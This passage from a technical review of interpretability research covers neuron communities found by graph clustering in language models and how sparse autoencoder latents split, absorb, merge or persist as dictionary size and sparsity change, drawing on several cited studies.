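Six may not be the right number of neurons for this mechanism. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts. Keeping only the strongest neuron gave an average divergence of 0.68, while keeping one pair gave 0.07, almost as good as the 0.06 for all six. Yet removing any one neuron, including the strongest, made almost no difference. The neurons seem to be redundant, so the tests show that the group matters as a whole but not exactly which neurons belong in it. Other communities are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

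Thousands of other communities passed, including ones that close brackets, choose between "is" and "are", add numbers, or complete phrases such as "each other". Together they explained 10.3% of the new prompts in at least one layer. For 8.7% of prompts, a single community explained at least four layers, and for 3.3%, a single community explained at least twelve.

With so many communities and sets of layers to try, some will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community the same size. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Roughly 7 of those 10 percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together.

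In the same run, the choice of links mattered as much as it had in the MNIST networks. When Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by activation alone, the resulting communities explained 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities did. Choosing by gradient alone gave 6.3%, and choosing by the product of the two gave the full 9.9%. Groups based only on which neurons are active together, without regard to their effect on the output, may therefore be poor candidates for mechanisms, even if they are stable.

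The communities leave 89.7% of prompts unexplained. The predictions on some of these prompts may depend on too many neurons for any small group to explain. The method could also be missing groups, because it uses only the last token of each prompt and can't put a neuron in two communities at the same resolution. Shilov and colleagues say that the results are sensitive to the data used to build the graph, so 10.3% isn't an upper limit on the share of prompts that communities can explain.

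### Does any resolution stand out?

At $\gamma = 256$, 5,281 communities passed the tests on at least ten new prompts. Shilov and colleagues don't give this count for other resolutions, but they do give the share of prompts explained. They tried 14 values of $\gamma$, from 0.25 to 2,048, and worked out which combinations explain the most:

| Values of $\gamma$ | Share of new prompts explained |
|---|---|
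| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128 and 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64 to 1,024 (five values) | 10.13% |
| 32 to 1,024 (six values) | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

No one resolution stands out for the whole model. The best single value, 256, explains only a little over half of what all 14 explain together, and the best pair doesn't include it. The range from 128 to 512 isn't a plateau either, because adding 128 and 512 to 256 raises the share explained from 5.74% to 9.03%. Combining the three partitions would add little if their communities were nearly the same.

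Still, nearly all the useful communities appear at resolutions between 32 and 1,024, and the other eight values add less than 0.1 percentage points. Shilov and colleagues chose the same six values when they repeated the selection on the prompts used to build the graph. The levelling off in the table shows that six partitions are enough to find nearly everything this method can find, but it doesn't show that the partitions themselves stop changing.

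The values of $\gamma$ also depend on the amount of data. With z-scores as link strengths, two groups merge if the average z-score over all pairs of neurons, one from each group, exceeds $\gamma$. On the usual definition, z-scores grow with the square root of the number of prompts. In the same model, a community found at $\gamma = 256$ with ten million prompts would therefore appear at about $\gamma = 81$ with one million.

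These results fit a model whose mechanisms each have their own scale, like the graphs of small and large cliques that no single $\gamma$ could divide correctly. One could test this by following each community across resolutions. For example, the neurons for "an" might stay together from 64 to 512, and those for addition only from 32 to 128. Each group would then have a plateau even though the network as a whole had none. Shilov and colleagues don't report the range of resolutions over which individual communities persist.

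### Communities without distinct functions

Studies with coarser nodes have had mixed results. In Wang's graph of attention heads in GPT-2, one community contains all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating this community removes 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from the text. This shows that a group found from weights alone can contain a known mechanism. But ablating any group that includes all five heads would probably have a similar effect, so the result is weak evidence for where the community's boundaries should be.

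Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, treated whole weight matrices as nodes and reached a more negative result. They used ChatGPT to label the questions in 174 multiple-choice datasets with the skills they require, from a list of 53 that includes planning and reading. They then pruned three Llama-family models separately for each dataset to see which matrices kept the most weights. Two matrices are strongly linked if they matter for the same skills.

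Bhandari and colleagues ran Louvain 100 times and recorded how often each pair of matrices ended up in the same group. They then clustered this table of frequencies to get one consensus partition. This reduces the effect of chance, but it can't show that the number of groups is natural. Their final number of groups is the largest that the last clustering step gave.

The communities of matrices had different mixes of skills, which is unsurprising because the links were based on shared skills. A more independent check was to cluster the skills by the matrices they rely on and compare the result with four categories from cognitive science, such as language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for unrelated ones, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08.

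Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, training only the matrices in one community on datasets that matched its skills. This changed the weights more than training a random set of matrices did, but accuracy was no better, and training all the matrices worked best. They conclude that skills in these models are spread across communities.

This is evidence against specialised groups of matrices, but not strong evidence. The random sets replaced each matrix with one of the same type from a layer or two away, which could well have a similar function. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn something new, rather than which parts already perform the task. The result doesn't conflict with the neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B, since a graph of whole matrices would not reveal six neurons.

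Finer nodes don't guarantee distinct groups either. Liu studied neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M that have an unusually large influence on the prediction of rare tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these neurons didn't form the clear clusters one might expect of a specialised mechanism. Their modularity was 0.11 for neurons that promote the prediction and 0.07 for those that suppress it, against 0.09 for random sets of neurons of the same size. The Louvain algorithm divided both the influential and the random neurons into about two communities on average.

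## How sparse autoencoder latents change with dictionary size

Unlike the groups in a partition, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can separate mechanisms that share neurons. But an SAE's dictionary size (the number of latents available) and sparsity both act much like a resolution parameter. Sparsity is usually measured as $L_0$, the average number of latents active on a token. Researchers control it through the penalty $\lambda$, or directly in a *TopK* SAE, which keeps only the $k$ most active latents.

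A larger dictionary can include narrower latents. With a lower $L_0$, each active latent must account for more of the activation vector, which favours latents that represent combinations of features.

Reconstruction error does not show where a plateau might be. Shi and colleagues report a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of variance is $0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317}$ for $m$ latents. This is about 31% with 16,384 latents and 25% with 131,072. Each doubling removes about 20% of the error above the 18.6% floor, whatever the starting size, so no size stands out, and finding a plateau requires examining the latents themselves.

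### What the first dictionaries showed

In the base64 example from 2023, the three latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary together covered the same text as the single latent in the 512-latent one. The letter and digit latents differ partly because of how the model's text is split into tokens. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so a digit token is never followed by another. The digit latent therefore gives digits less support as the next token. Bricken and colleagues interpreted the third latent from its response to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

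The latents produced by other splits also made different words more likely. The smallest dictionary had one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", while another latent for "the" raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

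Small dictionaries tended to have latents for a token or for a context, and larger ones had latents for a token in a context. A latent for "the" in machine learning text could descend from both a latent for "the" and a latent for machine learning, which may be why latents merged as well as split. The exact pattern of splits and merges also depends on how similar two latents' activations must be for the latents to be linked. Bricken and colleagues set this threshold at about 0.4, partly to keep the graph readable.

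They conjectured that the idealised "true features" come in clusters with similar directions, because the features in a cluster have similar effects. For instance, features for full stops in different contexts should all raise the probability of a space followed by a capital letter. A small dictionary would then cover each cluster with a single latent, so choosing the right size would matter less. The conjecture implies that latents should stop splitting once every true feature has its own latent, but their experiments didn't reach that point.

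"Towards Monosemanticity" compared two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. Latents from a 4,096-latent dictionary had a median correlation of 0.72 with their closest match in the other model, against 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that the latents reflect something both models learned. The comparison can't show that 4,096 is the right dictionary size, because it covered only that size.

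### Finer features, combinations or slices

The simplest explanation of splitting is that the network itself has the finer features. The different predictions for "the" support this, because a network that treated all mathematical text alike would not need separate latents.

A second explanation is that larger dictionaries combine features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the two separate latents add $1 + 1 = 2$ to the sparsity penalty, while a "blue square" latent adds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Combining them lowers the penalty even if colour and shape are independent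 and the network does nothing specific to blue squares. With ten colours and ten shapes, this takes 100 latents instead of 20, so only a large dictionary can do it.

The third possibility is that the network represents something continuous, and each latent covers one slice of it. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Suppose an SAE covers a circle of radius 1 with $n$ evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The worst squared error is $\sin^2(\pi/n)$, which is about 15% of the activation's squared length for 8 latents, 4% for 16 and 1% for 32. Adding latents keeps improving the fit, but no number of slices is more natural than another, and the circle still has only two dimensions.

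Something similar happens in Llama-3.1-8B. Bhalla and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, tested five SAE designs on curved representations of this kind. The variance explained kept rising as they allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions the representation occupied. In the representation of calendar years, most of the dictionaries learned some latents that responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

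Some splits fit none of these explanations. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues studied the order of two names in a sentence, a property with only two values, and found it spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no clear theme, and the sets barely overlapped. A property with two values doesn't have ten finer versions, so this split looks more like an effect of the training objective. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have separate causal roles, which would be necessary to count them as ten mechanisms.

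### How a broad latent develops gaps

Splitting isn't necessarily a problem if the pieces are easy to recognise. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how SAEs represent the first letter of a word. In one SAE on Gemma 2 2B, they found a latent for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a lowercase "l". Someone who wants to detect all words starting with L can use both latents.

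They also found a less obvious failure, called *feature absorption*. Another SAE on the same model had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a simple classifier trained on the same activations recognised its first letter. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "S" direction.

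Chanin and colleagues ablated the latents one at a time to test whether this affected the model's output. Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the correct letter's score relative to other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Ablating the "short" latent made little difference once they had removed the "S" component from its direction. So the "short" latent had taken over the causal role of "starts with S" for this one word.

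A hierarchy of two features shows why the sparsity penalty favours this. Let the parent feature be "starts with S", with direction $w_1$, and let the child be "is the word *short*", with direction $w_2$. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the child is present only when the parent is. The parent appears alone with probability $p_1$ and together with the child with probability $p_2$. Two dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly:

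| Dictionary | Active on other "S" words | Active on "short" | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for each feature | $w_1$ | $w_1$ and $w_2$ | $p_1 + 2p_2$ |
| Absorption | $w_1$ | $w_1 + w_2$ (one latent) | $p_1 + \sqrt{2}\,p_2$ |

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four toy features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. In a second case, one feature was the child of another, with the parent present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so $p_1 = 0.20$ and $p_2 = 0.05$. The average penalty is then 0.30 for the first dictionary and 0.27 for the second. The SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features.

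Shi and colleagues describe a series of intermediate dictionaries between the two solutions. Each reconstructs the inputs perfectly, and the penalty falls from one to the next, so training can move towards absorption without obstruction. They caution that this doesn't prove that the best dictionary always shows absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common with larger dictionaries and greater sparsity. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35%. These rates depend on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspecting examples, and they cover only first letters. They may also be too low, because a case counts only if the main latents are completely off and one other latent clearly takes over.

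Absorption also makes it harder to tell whether the same parts reappear at another dictionary size. In the toy hierarchy, the parent latent has the same decoder direction with and without absorption, so comparing decoder directions would give a perfect match even though only one of the two latents is active on "short". The encoder direction changes from $w_1$ to $w_1 - w_2$, but the two have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.7.

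Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, called *hedging*. An SAE with fewer latents than features can lower its error by merging features that often occur together. The best sparsity setting also varies. The "first letter" latents in Gemma 2 2B were most accurate with an $L_0$ of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the results differed from letter to letter. A single choice of dictionary size and sparsity may therefore be too coarse for some features and too fine for others, as a single $\gamma$ was for graphs with both small and large cliques.

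### Which latents can coexist

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a general condition for two latents to remain separate in an optimal dictionary. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the directions of latents $i$ and $j$, let $f_j$ be the activity of latent $j$, and let $\bar{f}_j$ be its average over all inputs. If latent $j$ is sometimes off, the condition for the pair amounts to

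$$\min_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j}{\bar{f}_j} \;\le\; 1 - \cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{f_i = 0} \frac{f_j}{\bar{f}_j}$$

where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which latent $i$ is off. For perpendicular directions the middle term is 1, so latent $j$ must sometimes be at least as active as its average while latent $i$ is off, and sometimes no more active than that. Independent, sparse features easily satisfy this. So do mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish".

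A parent and child latent don't meet this condition. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, its activity is zero whenever "dog" is off, so the maximum is zero. The condition then holds only if $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both latents. It can make the latents mutually exclusive either by replacing "dog" with a latent for each breed (splitting) or by restricting "dog" to the dogs that have no latent of their own (absorption).

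An SAE on GPT-2 small passed this test for all 14 million pairs among its 3,700 most active latents, but the result depended on the text. On French Wikipedia, a latent that responded to French loan words in English was active so often that it was always on when a certain grammatical latent was. So whether two latents look like parent and child can depend on the dataset. More importantly, the disappearance of a broad latent from a larger dictionary is not evidence that the network lacks the broad feature, because the training objective would remove the latent even if the network had the feature.

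The theory also implies that, with unlimited latents, giving each input its own latent is an optimal solution. If an input activates two latents in different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with a lower penalty. Fewer latents are enough if many inputs lie along the same ray from the SAE's bias. Splitting then ends, and the number of latents reflects the shape of the data. For example, an SAE with 30 latents used only four on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, one for each arm.

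In general, the point at which splitting would stop depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the remaining error on some input has length $r$. A new latent pointing along that error, with a small activity $a$, reduces the squared error by about $2ra$ and adds $\lambda a$ to the penalty, so it is worth adding if $r > \lambda/2$. Splitting ends only when the error on every input has length at most $\lambda/2$. An unlimited dictionary may therefore produce a finite set of latents, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, but a smaller $\lambda$ could give a larger set. I see no reason to consider any one of these sets privileged.

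Trained SAEs may not learn these solutions, even though the objective favours them. Alexis D. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with 256 known features, and none merged a parent and child as the theory predicts, even when every feature belonged to such a pair. Splits appeared only when the dictionary doubled from 256 to 512 latents, and then in 5 of 20 runs. These data were harder than the toy data on first letters, with an average of up to eight features active at once in 64 dimensions.

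### Moving latents between dictionaries

If a larger dictionary only splits the latents of a smaller one, it should contain no new information. Leask and colleagues tested this with *SAE stitching*, adding latents from one SAE to another or swapping latents between SAEs. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B.

Each latent in the larger SAE was compared with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error. These are called *novel latents*. Adding more similar latents usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. These *reconstruction latents* had to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

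Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher when this latent was active than when it wasn't, while the larger SAE's was only 0.29 higher. This shows that the smaller dictionary had missed something rather than just describing it more coarsely. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents reduced error by about 10%.

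Leask and colleagues moved step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. On average, both adding and swapping reduced the error. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that they combined those latents' concepts, as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

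The division between novel and reconstruction latents isn't sharp. The similarities vary continuously, and Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma instead of 0.7. Novel latents are also consistent with the conjecture of an idealised set, because the conjecture allows small dictionaries to be incomplete. Challenging it requires showing that something is wrong with the latents in large dictionaries.

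### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. It breaks latents into *meta-latents*, much as an ordinary SAE breaks activation vectors into latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". A rugby latent broke down into meta-latents for sports, words starting with "R", Ireland, and sports leagues. To test whether the meta-latents' descriptions were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions for one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the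 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size (3,072 latents). Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest directions from smaller SAEs and retraining just the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The larger dictionary therefore seems to contain many combinations of things that smaller dictionaries represent separately. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of atomic units, because small dictionaries leave things out and large ones combine things into single latents.

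The evidence against atomic latents is weaker than the examples suggest. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, leaving almost half of the variation between latents unexplained. Researchers also choose the number of meta-latents, and a meta-SAE of a different size might divide the Einstein latent differently. Shi and colleagues add that the method analyses only directions. It doesn't test whether the network uses "scientist" and "German" separately when it processes Einstein's name.

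Bricken and colleagues would also expect shared components. If "Einstein" and "scientist" both make words about physics more likely, their directions should overlap even if the network treats Einstein as a separate unit. To distinguish the two accounts, one could remove the "German" component from the Einstein latent and see whether the model loses only predictions related to Germany. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

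### Training the same SAE again

If one dictionary size were privileged, SAEs of that size should learn much the same latents in every run, and SAEs with more latents than that should agree less. Overlap between seeds does fall as dictionaries grow, but there is no obvious peak. Leask and colleagues trained two GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents as a control, and these shared 94% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found an overlap of 42% with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, and the 30% mentioned earlier was for 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

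These figures come from different models and SAE designs, so they don't form a single curve. But Paulo and Belrose varied the size on Pythia alone, and overlap fell there too as the size grew. It also fell when they allowed more latents to be active, and rose with longer training. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had higher overlap than TopK SAEs. The high overlap at small sizes doesn't make a small size privileged, since clusterings with too few groups can also be very stable.

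Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia with different random seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as country names in citations of US court cases, so a single run seems to miss interpretable features that another would find.

The latents that don't reappear may matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. A latent from one run reappeared in another with an average probability of about 0.75, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate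 for their lower activity.

The shared subspaces of these unstable latents are reproducible but large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of another, so agreement between runs has to be well above 60% to show that their subspaces cover the same region.

### Dictionaries with several levels

Since a flat dictionary tends to lose either broad latents or narrow ones, some designs keep several levels in one SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts the latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a longer list that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. With a set of list lengths $\mathcal{M}$, the reconstruction part of the loss is

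$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - b_d - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \right\|^2$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The researcher either fixes the lengths in advance or draws them at random for each batch.

This discourages absorption. In the toy hierarchy, suppose that "starts with S" is in the shortest list and "short" is only in the longer one. On the word "short", the shortest list has a squared error of 1 if the "S" latent is active and 2 if it is off. Switching it off reduces the sparsity penalty by only about $0.59\lambda$, so with a small $\lambda$ it no longer lowers the total loss.

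*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Matryoshka SAEs as the best or nearly the best at removing a chosen concept and at several related tasks, and says their results hold steady or improve as the dictionary grows. It also notes that different training runs or sparsity levels are not guaranteed to produce the same latents. A Matryoshka SAE can therefore reduce absorption without showing which latents are the right ones.

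The order of the latents also doesn't show which narrow latent belongs to which broad one. Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test gives false positives. A latent for times of day and weekdays appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was very weakly active on those words. Another latent, active on 20% of all tokens, appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both latents to align with the child's concept, which they estimate with a separate classifier.

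The Tree SAE builds parent-child relationships between latents into its architecture. Each latent below the top level may have a parent and can be active only when that parent is. During training, the algorithm periodically moves unused children to parents that are often active or reconstruct their inputs badly.

Cao and colleagues compared four designs with 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, at four levels of sparsity. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and far fewer latents that looked like combinations. The Tree SAE reconstructed activations better than the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs and had substantially more parent–child pairs that passed both tests. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they covered different cases. The matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which selects latents one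 after another, reconstructed activations best but had more splitting and absorption than the TopK SAE.

These results show that broad and narrow latents can coexist without much loss, but the researcher chooses the levels. Cao and colleagues trained Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with two levels and with four, and both versions kept their advantage on splitting and absorption. That would be surprising if the network had exactly two levels or exactly four. A tree also allows each latent only one parent, while the latent for "the" in machine learning text seems to have two. Some pairs in the Tree SAE failed the alignment test, and many of its latents were never active, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

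A Matryoshka SAE with randomly drawn list lengths has no fixed levels, so it is a fairer test of whether the network has distinct scales. If it does, the latents might become more specific in a few clear steps along the list, and the steps should come at the same places in every run. A gradual change would suggest a continuum. Either result would need to be compared with one from data that have no hierarchy, to show how much of the pattern comes from the training method.

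## Evidence that some features persist at every dictionary size

Peng and colleagues argue that a language model has a fixed set of features, even if latents keep changing as a dictionary grows. In their *atomic theory*, the model builds its representations from these features, some broad and some narrow. A small SAE learns only the most common ones, and a larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. Many latents of a small dictionary should then be *persistent*, meaning they have a close match in every larger dictionary.

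### A unique set of atoms

The theory starts from one postulate. For every input $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = A z(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $M$ features are the *atoms*, $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, and $z_i(x) \ge 0$ is its activity. At most $K$ atoms are active on any input. The directions must also differ enough that two different combinations of $K$ atoms never give the same vector. Formally, $\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries.

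Suppose that a rival dictionary has $m$ latents, uses at most $k$ of them on any input, meets the same condition and also reproduces every representation exactly. Peng and colleagues prove three things about it:

- It can't use fewer active latents than the atoms do, so $k \ge K$.
- If it is smaller ($m < M$), it must use at least twice as many on some input, so $k \ge 2K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, it is the same dictionary in a different order.

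With 3,000 atoms and 10 active at a time, for example, a rival with 2,999 latents would sometimes need 20.

The proof assumes that every set of $K$ atoms occurs together, in varied proportions. The mixtures of $K$ atoms then fill a $K$-dimensional space. A finite number of lower-dimensional spaces can't cover it, so some set of $k$ rival latents must span all of it, which requires $k \ge K$. The proof of the second result links each atom to the rival latents needed to build it. If $k < 2K$, every atom can be paired with a different rival latent, so the rival has at least $M$ latents.

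Hierarchies violate this assumption, because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". If $i$ is the parent and $j$ the child, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\, a_i + z_j (a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

so the child's direction isn't unique. Peng and colleagues point out that both latents are still active on exactly the same inputs. For broad and narrow features, then, the theory settles when each is active but not every direction.

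### What a small dictionary should learn

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$ and reconstruct imperfectly. The *recovery principle* covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ordered from most to least common. The *tail mass* $T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$ adds up the shares of all atoms after the $m$-th. If a dictionary of size $m$ uses at most $K$ latents at a time and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it contains a close match for every atom with

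$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$.

A dictionary can keep the $m$ most common atoms and drop the rest, with an average error of at most $K\,T(m)$. A dictionary that misrepresents an atom far more common than all the dropped atoms combined would have a much larger average error. A latent for "tree beside a sidewalk" would not be enough, because trees occur in other settings too. Covering all these combinations with few active latents requires the direction they share, which is the direction for "tree".

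If prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the tail mass is roughly proportional to $1/m$ and the condition becomes $i \le \sqrt{m/C}$. If $C$ were 1, the guarantee would cover 64 atoms in a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 in one of 131,072. With an exponent of 1.2, the number of covered atoms grows only as the sixth root of $m$.

The value of $C$ in the proof exceeds $10^{3000}$ when $K = 32$, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any undersized dictionary that people could train. Peng and colleagues describe the guarantee as weak and rely on simulations to show that SAEs do better. In simulated data with 4,096 known atoms, eight active at a time, about 94% to 96% of latents were persistent when the SAE also used eight latents at a time.

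### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two *embedding models*, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors for about 90 million questions and passages.

In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of Gemini directions and 69.4% of Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When matching instead required an activity correlation of at least 0.7, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Chance can't explain the direction matches, since two random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

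They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a new seed, which shows how many matches are lost without any change in size:

| Latents | Gemini: match in a second run of the same size | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because latents in the smallest dictionary are matched against eight larger dictionaries, and those in the dictionary of 32,768 against only two. Still, at 32,768 latents, nearly as many have no match under a new seed as have no match in larger dictionaries. At 512, only 8% have no match under a new seed, while 41% have none in larger dictionaries. Many latents in the smallest dictionary are therefore reproducible at that size but don't persist at larger sizes.

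Persistent latents also tend to be more prevalent, as the recovery principle predicts. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. The association was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

The second test used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on five mixtures of texts, such as one with Wikipedia data and one without. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the overlap was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. The upper end of the SAE range is less impressive because one mixture contained the other four. Principal components are also an easy baseline to beat, since they must be perpendicular to one another and can rotate when the data change slightly.

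As a stricter baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2. Few of the latents recurred across seeds, whereas a large share did on the trained model. So SAEs trained with different seeds don't simply find the same latents in any network.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the work, adds the prediction that different embedding models share features. About 11,000 pairs of latents from the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, covering 8% of each dictionary, have an activity correlation of at least 0.7. This is weak support for a universal list of atoms, though SAEs trained on two models could find different atoms even if both models represent the same ones.

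The third test used known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species from kingdom to genus. For each category, Peng and colleagues picked the latent that best identified it on one set of examples and scored it on another. Average scores at every level were highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so the improvement on narrow categories didn't make detection of broad ones worse. However, no SAE reliably detected a city's continent until the text included a question about it, so a broad category can apply to an input without being active in the input's representation.

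### Parents that disappear and return

The words starting with "a" show how a broad latent can vanish at intermediate sizes. For three of the Gemini dictionaries, the table gives the share of words in each group on which the best latent for "a" was active:

| Latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

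Peng and colleagues call this *mesoscale splitting*. At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of the words that the "a" latent missed. At 131,072, those latents still existed, but the "a" latent was active on nearly all the words again.

They explain it with *molecules*, latents whose directions mix several atoms. Suppose every pet is either a cat or a dog, equally often, and each atom has activity 1 when present. With one latent for the family, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and the latent is active on all pets. With two latents, the best directions are "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and neither latent covers all pets. With three, the SAE can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, so a latent active on all pets returns. The prefix latents fit this pattern. The "ab" latent at dictionary size 2,048 was about 0.85 "ab"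 plus 0.36 "a" in terms of the largest dictionary's directions.

The pet example doesn't explain the last step. Two molecules already reconstruct both animals perfectly with one active latent each, while the separate atoms need two active latents per animal. Adding a third latent doesn't help unless the activities of "pet" and "dog" vary independently, as the hierarchical version of the recovery principle assumes. Even then, the SAE must be allowed enough active latents to use both at once.

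The number of active latents allowed in the SAEs increased with dictionary size, from 32 at sizes up to 4,096, to 64, and then to 128 at the two largest sizes. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every size, mesoscale splitting disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits the theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it removes the evidence that adding latents alone brings back a lost parent.

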